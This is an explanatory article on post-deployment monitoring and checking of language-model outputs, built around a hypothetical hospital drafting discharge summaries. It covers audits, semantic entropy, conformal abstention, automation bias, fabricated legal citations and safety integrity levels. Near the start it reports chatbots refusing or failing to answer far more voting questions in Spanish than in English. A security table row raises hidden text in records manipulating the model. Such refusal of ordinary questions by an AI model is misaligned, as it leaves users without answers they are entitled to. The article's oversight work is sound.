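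In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The share of answers that were wrong or out of date ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. The services refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

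NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that Anthropic disputed how the researchers had tested Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the part of the test that used the developer interface (API). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. Anthropic's objection is still reasonable in principle, because a test through the API can miss problems in the consumer product, as with the Claude Code faults. An outside monitor can guard against this by sending some of the same questions through both routes in every round. It should also keep the mix of routes constant, or a change in the testing could look like a change in accuracy.

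### The state of practice

Few organisations monitor AI systems this systematically. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

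The broadest survey of the problem is the one by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The institute held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. They arrived at six kinds of monitoring, which would involve different questions at the hospital:

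| Kind of monitoring | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the drafts still as accurate as they were? |
| Operational | Does the service respond quickly and stay available? |
| Human factors | Do doctors still check the drafts carefully? |
| Security | Could text hidden in a record manipulate the model? |
| Compliance | Does the tool still meet privacy and medical rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the tool affect the health or wellbeing of whole groups of patients? |

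The survey records what practitioners find difficult and did not test which methods work. Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and did not know which commercial tools had been assessed. They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. Other barriers included the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of expanding human review as fast as companies introduce new systems.

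How often to monitor was an open question. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends more frequent and detailed monitoring for riskier systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or software updates. For the hospital, the number of drafts reviewed matters most, but the schedule matters too. Reviewing 400 drafts once a month instead of 100 a week would take the same work, but a problem that began just after a review would go unnoticed for a month.

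### Responding to an alarm

Some participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what organisations planned to do when they found an anomaly. The hospital should decide this before it switches the tool on, and name someone with the authority to switch it off. Its plan could have four steps.

To confirm an alarm, clinicians should quickly review a fresh random sample of perhaps 300 drafts. The weeks that triggered the alarm are a poor guide to the current error rate, because they were singled out for their high error counts. In the new sample, the hospital would expect about six serious errors at the old rate and twelve at double that rate. The chance of finding nine or more is about 85% if the rate has doubled and 15% if it has not changed.

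The hospital also has to check whether the standard of judgment has changed. Li does this for an automated grader by having it repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The drafting model cannot affect those old answers, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li made a grader stricter, this method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs in the main dataset. The hospital could check its human reviewers similarly by mixing old drafts into their work without telling them.

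The hospital should protect the patients most at risk even before a fall in accuracy is confirmed. It could require a full check of every draft for patients on blood thinners, or have doctors write those summaries themselves. Some failures are serious enough to justify stopping the tool without any statistics. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives the example of a system that sorts patients by urgency, where a single case sorted without the patient's vital signs triggers a plan to withdraw the system. Such a plan needs a workable substitute, and *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that monitoring is not enough without one. If the hospital has come to rely on the tool to save time, it must be able to find enough doctors at short notice to write the summaries.

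Returning to an earlier model or prompt helps only if the new one caused the decline in accuracy. If accuracy fell because a hospital opened a unit for more complicated patients, the old version may do just as badly, or worse. Running both versions on the same recent records can show which is better.

Before lifting the restrictions, the hospital should revalidate the repaired system on the reference questions and on a fresh audit sample, including extra cases from any group for which it performed badly. The hospital can then reset the sum to zero. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating alarm thresholds after major changes, but the hospital should be careful not to accept a decline by accident. If the repaired system makes serious errors in 3% of drafts and the hospital adopts 3% as its new normal rate, the alarm will stop even though about 100 more patients a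 month than before will receive a seriously flawed draft.

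## Checking individual answers before they are used

When the error rate is at its normal 2%, the hypothetical hospital's monitoring raises no alarm, yet about 200 patients a month have a seriously flawed draft. To protect them, the hospital has to check each draft before a doctor signs it. A check can release the draft, flag it for closer review, or abstain, which means withholding the draft and passing the case to a person.

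### Fixed rules and source documents

The simplest check is a fixed rule. A program finds each drug and dose in the draft and compares them with a list of real drug names and maximum doses. The same draft always gets the same result, and anyone can read the rule. The program would stop a draft that prescribed 50 mg of a drug with a limit of 10 mg. But it would pass 5 mg for a patient who takes 2.5 mg, because 5 mg is under the limit.

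Comparing the draft with the patient's medication and allergy lists would also catch that error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial AI products wrote from medical consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them, often in the information on allergies and medicines.

Lawyers have a similar rule for citations. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a program that looks up each citation in a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it cannot find. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the program shows only that a case exists, so somebody still has to read the case to check that it supports the lawyer's point.

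To check meaning, a deployer can give a second language model the source documents and the draft, and ask it to list any conflicts. This works much better for wrong statements than for missing ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of consultations to build 495 test pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. Across eight designs, the checking models rated the flawed copy lower for 79–94% of added or altered facts but only 50–63% of omissions. Random scoring would give 50%.

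Rewording the instructions or asking eight times did not make the models usable for finding omissions. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both worked less well when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding was left out of the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion. The team works for a company that sells AI evaluation. Most of the team's checkers ran without extended reasoning, so other set-ups may do better.

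If all 200 of the hospital's flawed drafts had omissions like these, the better version would catch 74 of them and wrongly flag about 608 sound drafts.

### Repeated sampling and stated confidence

A deployer can also check an answer without source documents, by asking the model the same question several times and looking at how much the answers disagree. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a measure of this disagreement, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024. It compares the answers' meaning rather than their wording. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of "Toronto" and "The answer is Toronto", which count as the same answer.

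A second model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applied this formula to 15 answers per question and discarded questions with an entropy above a cut-off of either 0.6 or 0.3. Suppose the hospital's model reads a patient's notes 15 times and calls the valve's narrowing "moderate" nine times, "severe" five times and "mild" once. The entropy is 0.37, so a cut-off of 0.3 would withhold the answer and a cut-off of 0.6 would release it. If the notes contained a mistaken "severe" and the model repeated it all 15 times, the entropy would be zero and either cut-off would release the wrong answer.

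A discharge summary makes many statements, so a single entropy score for the whole text would mean little. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately by checking whether each of 25 other outputs supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Generating 25 extra drafts for every summary would mean 250,000 extra drafts a month for the hospital.

Newer methods combine semantic entropy with other signals or avoid generating extra outputs. *BEACON* (2026) uses semantic entropy as one of 31 signals, which include how much rephrasing the question changes the answer. On its own test questions, the chance that a hallucinated answer got a higher risk score than a correct one was 0.595 with semantic entropy alone, not much better than a coin toss, and 0.825 with the best combination of signals. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026)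 needs only one answer. It measures how uncertain the model was about each token and tests whether the pattern differs from that of sound answers. A deployer that receives only text cannot use this method, because it depends on the token probabilities.

Asking the model how confident it is takes less work. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that language models cannot reliably tell when users should distrust their answers. Even an accurate confidence figure may not help reviewers. If the hospital's model reported 98% confidence in every draft, the figure would be right on average, because 2% of drafts are seriously flawed, but nobody would know which drafts to check. The hospital can test whether the figures are useful by comparing them with reviewers' findings, to see whether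 drafts with lower stated confidence contain more errors.

### Abstaining to keep errors below a chosen level

Any of these scores needs a cut-off. Conformal methods use past cases to choose one that keeps errors below a chosen level on average, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. With a common version called conformal risk control, the hospital would:

1. Take *n* drafts that its clinicians have already reviewed, and give each a risk score.
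2. Choose the highest acceptable chance, α, that a draft is both seriously flawed and released.
3. For each possible cut-off, count *k*, the number of flawed drafts that would have scored low enough for release.
4. Use the most lenient cut-off for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the chance that the next draft is flawed. The hospital has reviewed 400 drafts and found 8 seriously flawed. If α is 1%, *k* can be at most 3, so the cut-off must stop at least five of the eight. If α is 0.2%, no cut-off qualifies, because the result is 1/401, or about 0.25%, even when *k* is 0. The hospital would have to withhold every draft until it had reviewed at least 499.

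This guarantee limits flawed releases as a share of all drafts produced, so the error rate among released drafts can be higher. If 2% of a hospital's drafts were flawed and it withheld half of all drafts at random, it would release about 100 flawed drafts for every 10,000 produced, which meets the 1% limit. But about 2% of the 5,000 released drafts would still be flawed. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among released answers is a more useful measure, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that controls it.

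There is also a minimum amount of withholding. If the model's error rate is μ, a method that works for any distribution has to withhold at least this share of cases, a result by Kotte that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports:

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

To get from 2% to 1%, the hospital would have to withhold at least 1.01% of drafts, or about 101 a month. That minimum would be enough only if every withheld draft was flawed. A poor risk score still allows a valid guarantee, but the hospital would have to withhold many more sound drafts.

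All conformal guarantees of this kind assume exchangeability, meaning that the reviewed and new cases were equally likely to come in any order. A new model, a new note template or a new unit for complicated patients can break this assumption. The hospital would then need fresh reviews to set a new cut-off. Because the assumption can fail, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) claims no conformal guarantee, although it also tunes its cut-off on past cases.

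Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across patients and may fail badly for those on blood thinners. It also covers only the errors that reviewers recognise. If they recognise 70% of serious errors, a 1% limit on recognised errors could allow a true rate of about 1.4%.

### How many flags people can handle

The hospital could use its automated grader to check every draft before a doctor signs it. The grader catches 80% of seriously flawed drafts and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. As calculated earlier, it would flag 552 of 10,000 drafts, of which 160 would be seriously flawed, and miss another 40 seriously flawed drafts. It would probably catch fewer than 80% if many of the errors are omissions.

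If a full review takes 15 minutes, the flags take 138 hours a month, compared with 2,500 hours to review every draft. The rate of false alarms largely determines both the workload and how much a flag means:

| Sound drafts wrongly flagged | Flags a month | Flags that are correct | Hours of review a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 258 | 62% | 65 |
| 4% | 552 | 29% | 138 |
| 10% | 1,140 | 14% | 285 |

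Doctors may start to skim flagged drafts if they find nothing wrong in seven out of ten. They may also check unflagged drafts less carefully, because only one in 236 is seriously flawed. A doctor who signs 20 unflagged drafts a week would see a serious error about once every twelve weeks.

A checker can therefore make the whole process worse. Suppose that doctors working without a checker catch 60% of the 200 flawed drafts and miss 80. If they use the checker's flags well, they might catch 90% of the flagged errors and 30% of the unflagged ones, and miss only 44. But if they review flagged drafts no more carefully than before and catch only 10% of the unflagged errors, they miss 100.

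### Human reviewers make mistakes too

Rules for high-stakes AI often require human oversight, but human reviewers also make mistakes. Checking can be very effective, though it takes time. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to 750 hours a month at one hospital.

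The same reviewers may do worse when the errors are subtle. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, but 55% of the largest and only 29% of the smallest. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, explains some of these misses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given the errors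 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Showing the model's sources does not reliably prevent mistakes. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 doctors who work in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

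The citations mattered most when the doctor was right and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. A citation can seem to support a wrong dose, for example, because the passage is about the right drug, even if it doesn't mention the dose. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

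Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit in which one of 50 emergency department drafts described treatment the patient had not received. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false statement, but the least experienced left it in.

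The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work.

### Invented cases in court

Court records document failures to check a model's answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

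*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Hicks reports that the total had passed 2,000 by November, and that more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers. Lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign, and looking up a case takes minutes, so the cases involving them strongly suggest that requiring a professional's signature does not ensure that anyone has checked the text.

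The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations the courts missed. The rise since May could reflect wider use of AI or better detection. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) found that 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected British entries involved people who represented themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors.

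### When checks miss the same errors

A hospital might add a second check to make up for a weak one. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if flaws in the drafts that get past the checker are no harder for doctors to spot than flaws in the others. In that case, if the checker misses 20% of flawed drafts and doctors miss 40%, together they miss 8%, or 16 of every 200.

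Omissions are often hard for both. Suppose half of the 200 flawed drafts have an omission and half have a wrong statement:

| Kind of error | Drafts | Checker misses | Doctors miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 100 | 35% | 70% | 24.5 |
| Wrong statement | 100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| All | 200 | 20% | 40% | 25 |

The overall miss rates are the same as before, but 25 flawed drafts now get past both checks instead of 16. In general, if two checks have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss an error is

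$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In this example ρ is only about 0.23, but it increases the number of missed drafts by more than half.

An experiment with AI reviewers found a similar gap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems or settings from five makers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the best from each of the other four makers caught 60, 57, 42 and 30. If these five systems' misses had been independent, together they would have missed about two errors. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven errors, which were all omissions. Combining systems still helped a lot, catching 93 errors in total, but Litvak did not measure how many false alarms they raised.

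Checking answers with a model from a different company only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore overlap more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge tended to be wrong on the same cases, and that using them in sequence brought only small gains. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that statistical methods that assume independent errors fail when models share them.

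The hospital gains more from checks that work in different ways than from similar ones. For example, a program that copies the medication list from the record does not depend on how a language model reads the notes. The hospital should also audit signed summaries, because that is the only way to find out how many errors got past every check.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some remedies are designed to direct reviewers' attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher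 than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, and the light could wrongly turn green if all three models made the same mistake.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer should also make them less likely to follow it blindly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on such "cognitive forcing" and concludes that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. However, three versions of it failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective versions also tend to frustrate users, who might then look for ways around them.

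*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 US doctors. Those who answered before consulting a version of GPT-4 scored 82%, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75%. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial is a weak test of whether making an independent judgment first protects doctors against bad advice. The transcripts also suggested that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's analysis, even though the AI was instructed to work independently. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore not show the checker the doctor's opinion.

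Before opening a model's draft of a discharge summary, a doctor could list the three or four facts that the next doctor most needs. Comparing the draft with this list might reveal omissions, though the hospital would have to test whether it does. Asking the doctor for a full judgment first would mean having them write the whole summary, which would remove the reason for using the tool.

Making the draft easier to check may also help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. The software could show the relevant sentence of the scan report beside "severe aortic stenosis". Given the findings of Chanda and colleagues, the hospital should test whether doctors notice when that sentence does not support the statement in the draft.

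The hospital can measure how well doctors catch errors by planting some. It could insert 30 drafts with known serious errors into a month's work, and have software block them from entering any patient's record. If doctors caught 18, their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. A fall over several months would suggest that they were checking less carefully. The planted errors should include omissions and resemble errors found in past audits, because doctors who catch obvious mistakes may still miss the ones the model makes.

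## Matching the depth of scrutiny to the harm an error could do

Audits, automated checks and planted errors all take staff time, so a hospital cannot apply them equally to everything a model writes. Suppose the hypothetical hospital used its model for two more tasks and split its 100 weekly reviews equally among the three. It would review only 33 discharge summaries a week, and its chart would take about 13 weeks instead of four to detect a doubling of serious errors.

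The usual solution is to match scrutiny to criticality. When the possible harm is greater, or an output would lead to it more directly, an organisation should demand stronger evidence before it starts using the model, monitor the outputs more closely and have people review more of them.

Criticality depends on the task, not on the model itself. The same hosted model might write appointment reminders and suggest morphine doses, and its score on a medical exam does not show how much scrutiny either task needs. Criticality also depends on what people do with the output. A suggested dose is more critical if a nurse gives it immediately than if a pharmacist first calculates the dose independently.

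### Integrity levels in machinery and aircraft

Engineers have graded safety systems this way for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and computerised safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, which apply to safety functions such as shutting down a plant when the pressure gets too high. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously about once a year, and the owner will accept a burst only once in 5,000 years. The shutdown may then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. The same controller might not need a level on a tank of cold water, where a failure would do little harm.

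The software company itemis lists the failure rates for each level in its glossary:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (functions that rarely have to act) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

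Critical functions in railway signalling often require level 4, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*. The hospital's 2% rate would fall in the lowest band, but the comparison is loose because drafting a summary is not a safety function.

The numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Software, which does not wear out, fails when an input triggers a mistake that was there from the start. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces the standard's official explanation that engineers generally have to assess software qualitatively. For software, a higher level therefore means stricter design and testing methods, not a lower measured failure rate.

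DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, takes the same approach. It sets a level according to the worst effect that a failure of the software could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Required testing of the code's structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
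| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision goes each way at least once |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

An assessment of the whole aircraft system determines the level, so the same code could be level E in a seat-back screen and level A in the flight controls.

These methods do not transfer well to language models. A model runs the same short program for every prompt, so testing a single prompt could execute almost every statement in it and reveal nothing about how the model handles questions about heart valves. The next edition of IEC 61508 is meant to address AI. A draft published by the British standards body BSI sorts AI software into technology classes and applies extra requirements to one of them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for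 the new edition.

### Model influence and decision consequence

A simpler scheme comes from ASME V&V 40, a standard by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer simulations of medical devices. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted it for AI in a draft for drug companies. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) assesses a use by two factors:

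- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

The two factors together determine the "model risk", which rises as either does. The FDA stresses that this is "not risk intrinsic to the model".

In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model's output would be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high, and the model risk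 is therefore high.

The other example is a factory where an AI system uses photographs to check whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

That rating is open to question. Measuring a sample is a good way to catch a filling machine that underfills every vial, but a poor way to catch rare mistakes. Suppose 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the AI system passes them all. A sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including even one. The hospital's weekly audit has the same weakness. It measures the error rate, but it does not reduce the model's influence on patients whose drafts nobody audited. Doctors can do that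 only by actually checking every draft.

The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of an error without considering how they use the model. A hospital that followed this rule could not cite doctors' review of discharge summaries as a reason to rate them low-consequence. That review would count only towards a lower rating for the model's influence.

### The FDA's seven steps

The draft covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes uses that only make internal work more efficient, and it was not written for hospital paperwork. The hypothetical hospital could still borrow the seven steps:

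| Step | What the hospital might do for discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Ask what the next doctor needs to know about this stay |
| 2. Define the context of use | State that the model drafts from the notes and that a doctor edits and signs |
| 3. Assess the model risk | Rate the consequence as high and the influence as medium |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Define a serious error, set a limit and choose the sample |
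| 5. Carry out the plan | Review the drafts and the signed summaries |
| 6. Document the results and any deviations | Record, for example, that reviewers skipped a holiday week |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Approve, restrict or reject the use |

Most of the work is in the fourth step. The FDA wants companies to test a model on data that played no part in its development and to report results with confidence intervals. If people work with the model, the company should test the people and the model together. The draft sets no numerical limits. It requires stricter criteria and more detail for riskier uses, and leaves the specifics for the company and the agency to discuss.

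If the evidence is too weak at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the model's use.

A company that rents a language model would struggle with the fourth step, because providers usually withhold the model's design, its parameters and the data behind any pre-trained model, all of which the FDA asks for where applicable. The draft is more helpful on changes over time. It recommends continuing to monitor performance, deciding in advance what should trigger a new test, and repeating some of the steps when a change affects performance, though the deployer of a hosted model would first have to find out about the change.

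The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by mid-November 2026, almost two years after publishing it. The FDA's web page labels it "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as pending. But the agency has continued to work on the subject. In January 2026 it published ten principles developed with the European Medicines Agency, which are listed in its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that the FDA's drug centre added a supplement on software assurance for AI systems to its list of planned guidance in July. That month Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of this work uncertain.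 The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority.

### Three uses at one hospital

The table applies the two factors to three uses of the same model. The figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

| | Appointment letters | Discharge summaries | Dosing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision consequence | Usually low: a missed or wasted visit | High: wrong treatment after discharge | Very high: an overdose can kill |
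| Model influence | High: nobody reads the letter before it goes out | Medium: a doctor edits and signs | Low, if a pharmacist works out the dose separately |
| Tolerable error rate | 1% of letters sent | Serious errors in 0.5% of signed summaries | Fewer than 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 |
| Audit size | 100 letters a month | 100 drafts a week, with their signed versions | Every answer |
| Checks on each answer | A program compares the date, time and place with the booking system | A program checks medicines and allergies, an automated grader flags drafts, and a doctor reviews them | Fixed dose limits, then the pharmacist's own calculation |
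| Speed of detection | Within three months | A doubling within about five weeks | The same day |
| Fallback | A standard template | Doctors write the summaries | The pharmacist and the hospital's dosing tables |

For letters, the audit is small but sufficient. If reviewers find no errors in a quarter's 300 letters, the rate is probably below 1%.

The discharge summaries would exceed the error limit at first. On the earlier figures, doctors working without the automated grader let 80 flawed summaries a month through, or 0.8%. Good use of the grader's flags might cut this to 44, or 0.44%, which is just within the limit. Even then, the hospital could not be sure it had met the limit. In 26 weeks it would review 2,600 signed summaries and expect to find about 11 serious errors, which gives a 95% interval for the error rate of roughly 0.24% to 0.76%.

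For dosing advice, the hospital cannot show by sampling that the model's error rate is tolerable, so it has to reduce the model's influence instead. The pharmacist calculates the dose before seeing the model's answer, then compares the two. This way the model saves little time, but the comparison might reveal a mistake by the pharmacist. If even one dangerous answer gets past the dose limits, the hospital suspends the tool while somebody investigates.

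### Why testing cannot rule out rare errors

By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 dosing answers without finding a dangerous one to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is dangerous. At 100 answers a week, this would take nearly six years. If they found one dangerous answer, they would have to check about 47,000 in total, which would take more than nine years. Extra reviewers could finish sooner, but checking 30,000 answers at 15 minutes each would still take 7,500 hours of work.

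Reviewers' own mistakes also matter much more when errors are this rare. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the 30,000 answers would contain about three dangerous ones. Reviewers who wrongly flagged 1% of the sound answers would raise about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to resolve each one correctly.

The model is also unlikely to stay the same for six years. Chauvin and colleagues observed an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have less than a 1% chance of going six years without one. Some endpoints are much more stable than the average, but providers also retire old versions, and either kind of change could restart the count.

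In 1993 two NASA researchers showed how severe this problem is for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If *p* is the chance of failure on one input and the system receives *n* inputs, the chance of at least one failure is

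$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A flight-control system that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so *p* must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The tester could run many copies at once, but it would hardly help:

| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, the tester would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

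Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They calculated that if the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be safe enough, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

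The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also cannot show that the versions of a very reliable system fail independently, because their joint failures are as rare as the failures the tester wants to rule out.

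A hospital would make the same mistake if it multiplied the miss rates of its checks. Suppose the model gives a dangerous dose in 2% of answers, a checking program misses 5% of these, and a pharmacist misses 10% of dangerous doses overall. Multiplying the three rates gives one undetected dangerous dose in 10,000 answers, but if the pharmacist misses half of the doses that get past the program, the true rate is one in 2,000.

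The hospital's target is far more modest than the one for aircraft, and its system is also easier to test because it receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets even the aircraft standard, if it receives one input a month in use and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. They add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. A language model can write 30,000 answers quickly, but clinicians would need years to judge them.

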